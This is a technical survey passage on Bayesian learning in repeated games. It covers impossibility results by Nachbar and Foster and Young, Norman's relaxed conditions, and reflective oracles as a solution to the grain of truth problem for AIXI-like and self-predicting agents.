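Patient players are harder to analyze, because they might use predictable patterns of moves and threats. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict each other, there would be long stretches in which both randomized at every step. A player would then have to be indifferent between showing heads throughout the stretch and showing tails throughout it, but for almost all payoffs the player would prefer one to the other.

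The theorem holds for every prior, every discount factor below one and every way of learning from observed actions, as long as the random amounts are small. With probability one, some player's average squared forecasting error does not go to zero, and play does not come close to equilibrium. The result is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The payoffs vary continuously, so any particular opponent has probability zero in advance, and players who are uncertain over the whole range of payoffs need not have a grain of truth about the opponent they face.

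An outside observer may not be able to detect the failure. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of play match the equilibrium when players forecast from past frequencies, even though neither player ever uses the equilibrium strategy. The theorem also requires players to optimize exactly, always taking the better action however slight its advantage.

### Weaker requirements for learning

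Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's definition of learnability is too demanding. In one coordination game, both players earn 2 if the row player shows heads and the column player tails, 1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they show the same side. If the row player always shows heads, the evil twin also always shows heads, and both earn nothing forever. An optimizing opponent who could predict the row player would switch to tails. Bayesian players therefore only need to be able to learn paths of play that optimizing players would produce, and this path is not one of them.

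With this weaker requirement, learning and optimization are compatible in many coordination games. In one of Norman's examples, both players know that strategies depend on at most a fixed number of past steps, and start with uniform priors over all such strategies. If the limit on memory is high enough, the set contains nearly optimal strategies that lead to an approximate equilibrium. The players must know the limit, however, because strategies with unbounded memory that have looked alike so far can differ arbitrarily later.

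The conflict persists in matching pennies, at least when the players are not too patient. The twin gains whenever the matcher loses, so it can be an optimizer itself, which Norman calls an "evil genius". But Norman also reports a result by Yuichi Noguchi for games with small random changes to payoffs. Players with carefully chosen priors converge to approximate equilibrium if they optimize only approximately and their behavior varies smoothly with their beliefs. Foster and Young's result therefore does not extend to all nearly rational players.

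Alvaro Sandroni had relaxed Kalai and Lehrer's own condition in 1998. His version requires only that arbitrarily small changes to a player's beliefs would make them satisfy absolute continuity. The changed beliefs must give similar forecasts after every history, and the player's strategy must remain nearly optimal under them. Norman (2012), in *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity*, explains that this condition is necessary and sufficient for play to approach Nash equilibria. These equilibria are exact, but this does not contradict Levy's counterexample, because Sandroni's measure of closeness gives little weight to the distant future. The condition does not specify which priors players should choose, since it refers to the strategies they end up using, which depend on their priors.

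In Norman's 2012 model, players can instead abandon failing beliefs. A player whose beliefs do not come close to satisfying absolute continuity has a small probability of discarding them and drawing new ones at random, and every region of possible beliefs has some chance of being drawn. Eventually all the players hold beliefs close to the same equilibrium and stop revising them. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least λ, the chance of k failures in a row is at most (1 − λ)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. Play therefore converges in probability to a Nash equilibrium, whatever the original priors.

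The wait could be very long, since Norman's lower bound on λ falls exponentially with the number of players. A strict Bayesian would also object that the prior should already have accounted for any such change of mind. The rule for when to revise depends on how the player's beliefs compare with the strategies actually in use, which the players do not know.

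## Reflective oracles: a class of strategies that contains its own best responses

Nachbar's theorem still allows a large class of strategies to contain its own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one that includes every computable strategy. The strategies in this class are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015.

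### An oracle for questions about itself

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it may be unable to compute. A query to a reflective oracle is about whether a given program, which may toss coins, outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. The program may itself consult the same oracle.

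The oracle can answer consistently even when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. One such program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making r equal to 1. If r were above one half, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, making r equal to 0. Only r = ½ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may randomize.

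Some programs can run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. This step, called completion, turns every program into a proper probability distribution.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an oracle that never randomizes only moves Solomonoff's problem up a level. Even with the oracle's help, the predictions of the mixture over all hypotheses that are lower semicomputable with that oracle are incomputable. A stronger oracle could compute them, but it would also enlarge the class of hypotheses, and the new mixture's predictions would be incomputable even with the stronger oracle.

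Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash had used to prove that games have equilibria, to prove that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues then showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage k it assigns approximate answers to the first k queries and runs the programs in them for k steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it refines the answers and adds another query. If no refinement is consistent, it goes back and changes earlier answers.

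Each stage has finitely many options, and the rounded answers of a true reflective oracle always pass the test. The algorithm therefore backtracks to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge. As with Solomonoff's predictions, there is no general way to tell when the answers are close to their limits.

### How the class closes on itself

A Bayesian player in this class has to compute a mixture over the whole class and then find a best response to it.

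The oracle lets a program find the probability of any other program's next output by repeated halving. The program queries whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. Two programs can predict each other without an endless regress because neither has to run the other.

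To update the mixture, a program must divide by the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The program can get this number by querying the oracle about its own code. Each query concerns a shorter history, so the definition is not circular. Solomonoff's weights sum to less than one, and completion supplies the missing probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting strategy belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it.

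One more query picks the best of two actions. Suppose their expected values are 0.7 and 0.6. The player can construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.55

and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. The answer is yes, so the player takes the first action. If the two values are equal, the program's probability is exactly one half and the oracle may randomize, but either action is then optimal. Without the oracle, a program might never settle a tie. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs.

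The class therefore contains a Bayes-optimal strategy for every lower semicomputable prior over its strategies. Deterministic best responses also exist, such as the one that always takes the first action in a tie, but they are usually outside the class because a program would have to recognize ties.

The same method produces equilibria directly. If we define each player's program as a best response to the other players' programs, the oracle's answers make this circular definition consistent. The players are then in an exact Nash equilibrium, and they would also respond optimally to moves that no player makes in equilibrium.

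### What the 2016 paper left unproved

In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues worked mainly with a class of environments that could each contain other players. They wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" that Bayesian players converge in repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, point out that the paper doesn't prove this. The theorem requires separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, and the paper did not explicitly construct a suitable class of strategies.

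The later paper constructs that class and its dominant mixture and proves the convergence result. The players know the rules of a computable repeated game and see one another's actions. Each uses the mixture as its belief about every opponent and plays a best response in the class. For every ε > 0, with probability one, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also correct the 2016 claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

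### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Because of Nachbar's evil twins, deterministic strategies in the class still can't be best responses in matching pennies. But the argument applies to randomizing strategies only if each has a deterministic variant in the class. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition purity and describe a strategy that violates it.

Suppose all the programs are numbered. At step t, the new strategy queries the oracle on whether program t is more likely to show heads than tails after the current history, and then shows the side opposite to the oracle's answer. Any deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and at the step with that number it shows a side that the new strategy never shows there, so it is not a variant of the new strategy. The new strategy also has a number. At the step with that number, it becomes the self-contradicting program described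 above, so it must toss a fair coin.

In matching pennies, a best response in the class has to randomize. This requires an exact tie, which has probability zero under Foster and Young's random payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot cover payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can produce exact ties. The mixture includes programs that may never halt, and how the oracle completes them affects the player's forecasts.

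The two results are compatible because Foster and Young's theorem covers almost all payoffs, while the convergence theorem covers computable payoffs, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. An oracle chosen after the payoffs are drawn could make them computable, since every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. But that oracle would give each player access to the other's private payoffs, which Foster and Young's setting excludes.

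### Known and unknown games

If the players know they are playing matching pennies, the convergence theorem applies. Players who care almost only about the current round end up close to tossing fair coins, although Bayesian theory never requires anyone to randomize.

The outcome can be very different if they do not know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, neither player knows the rules or even that another player exists. Each sees only its own actions and rewards. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins 2/3 of the rounds and the mismatcher 1/3.

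The matcher could win every round by always showing heads, or the mismatcher could by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which departing from its pattern almost certainly leads to zero reward forever. Play never approaches an equilibrium, even though both players learn to predict their rewards correctly and both priors contain the true environment.

A mismatcher that knows the rules avoids this failure, because no belief about the opponent could make it accept 1/3 when a coin toss guarantees 0.5.

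Thompson sampling also prevents it, because a Thompson sampler sometimes acts on a hypothesis in which departing from the pattern is safe. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to one. This holds in every computable game, even if the players start out unaware of one another. Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that the prior weights sum to one, since the player draws an environment from them. Solomonoff's weights do not meet this condition, but giving the nth program a weight of 2^−n does.

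An ε-Nash equilibrium can be bad for every player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation under the threat of permanent defection if the players are patient enough. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. A player that has fallen into a trap still counts as successful, as in the single-agent case.

### Agents that predict their own actions

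AIXI assumes that it will carry out the actions it plans. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn to stay out.

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but they come from outside its hypothesis class unless that class is built with a reflective oracle. Wyeth shows that, with the oracle, a single mixture over actions and percepts agrees up to a constant factor with separate mixtures for each. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses separate mixtures. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow its predictions about itself. Catt and colleagues had assumed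 that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to its own hypothesis class, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class for which this is true.

An agent that predicts itself may also distrust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and could easily swim there, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that it would swim, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

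*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents like Self-AIXI can fail to reach optimal behavior even with a grain of truth. For any fixed number of planning steps, some universal machine gives the agent a dogmatic Solomonoff prior that causes this failure.

They also extend the theory to games between agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Suppose a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a probability q that its opponent will make the same choice as it does. Its expected payoff is 3q if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q) if it defects, so cooperating is better if q exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). A player that treats its opponent's action as independent of its own always defects. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational.

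Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always creates some link between an agent's policy and its environment, because a world whose parts share code has a shorter program. With reflective oracles, their agents have a grain of truth and converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Dogmatism may become worse, because an agent can treat any departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards.

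### One oracle for everyone

The convergence results for games require all players to consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, because they can break ties and complete programs in different ways. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. Each player's program is a best response to the other's. The oracle's answers could make both show heads, both show tails or both toss a coin. Wyeth and colleagues prove that any consistent answers about a self-contained group of programs can form part of a full reflective oracle, so each of these outcomes occurs under some oracle. If one player's oracle selects heads and the other's selects tails, both players confidently expect to match but earn 0.

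In this example the players might learn from repeated play, since always showing tails is a computable strategy. But an opponent with a different oracle can use strategies outside the player's class, and the player then has no grain of truth. Miller and Sanchirico's objection to shared lists of strategies therefore still applies, because the players must agree on an oracle even though they no longer need to agree on a narrow list.

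Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is critical and hard to justify, but they offer a partial defense. A single agent can reasonably use one oracle to model both itself and its environment, and the environment has to belong to the class but does not have to use the oracle. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might describe members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. This defense does not cover agents that different people build independently. Their designers could all run the same search for a limit-computable oracle, but they would first have to agree on the details of the search.

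Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions. This oracle does not arbitrarily complete programs that never halt, but it limits how often programs can consult it, so the agents can plan only approximately. All agents must still share the oracle, and the paper lists this "precomputed consistency" as a limitation.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues for dropping realizability instead, because the world is too complex for an agent's hypotheses to describe in full. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. In matching pennies, an agent that assumes nothing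 about its opponent tosses a fair coin and expects a reward of 0.5, without having to predict an opponent as powerful as itself.

Because of this caution, an agent that assumes nothing about its opponent defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting guarantees at least 1 and cooperating guarantees only 0. To do better, it needs a narrower hypothesis that is true of the opponent. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, since some useful hypothesis must still be true, even though it no longer has to be complete. Wyeth, who works on reflective oracles, finds the approach increasingly promising for agents with limited computing power.

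Kusum shows that a Bayesian predictor with a reflective oracle can learn incomplete hypotheses too. In one example, every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and perhaps incomputable. With a reflective oracle, the class contains a hypothesis that follows this rule on the even bits and copies the mixture's own forecasts on the odd bits. This hypothesis has the same log loss as the mixture on the odd bits and no loss on the even bits. So, by dominance, the mixture's total loss on the even bits is at most the length of the rule plus a constant, whatever the odd bits are. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn even this pattern, although a normalized version learns it.

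Kusum's result also helps when players use different oracles. Even if the opponent's full strategy is outside the predictor's class, the predictor learns any computable rule that the opponent's moves follow. But the result covers only prediction, not how to act when the rest of the opponent's behavior remains unpredictable.
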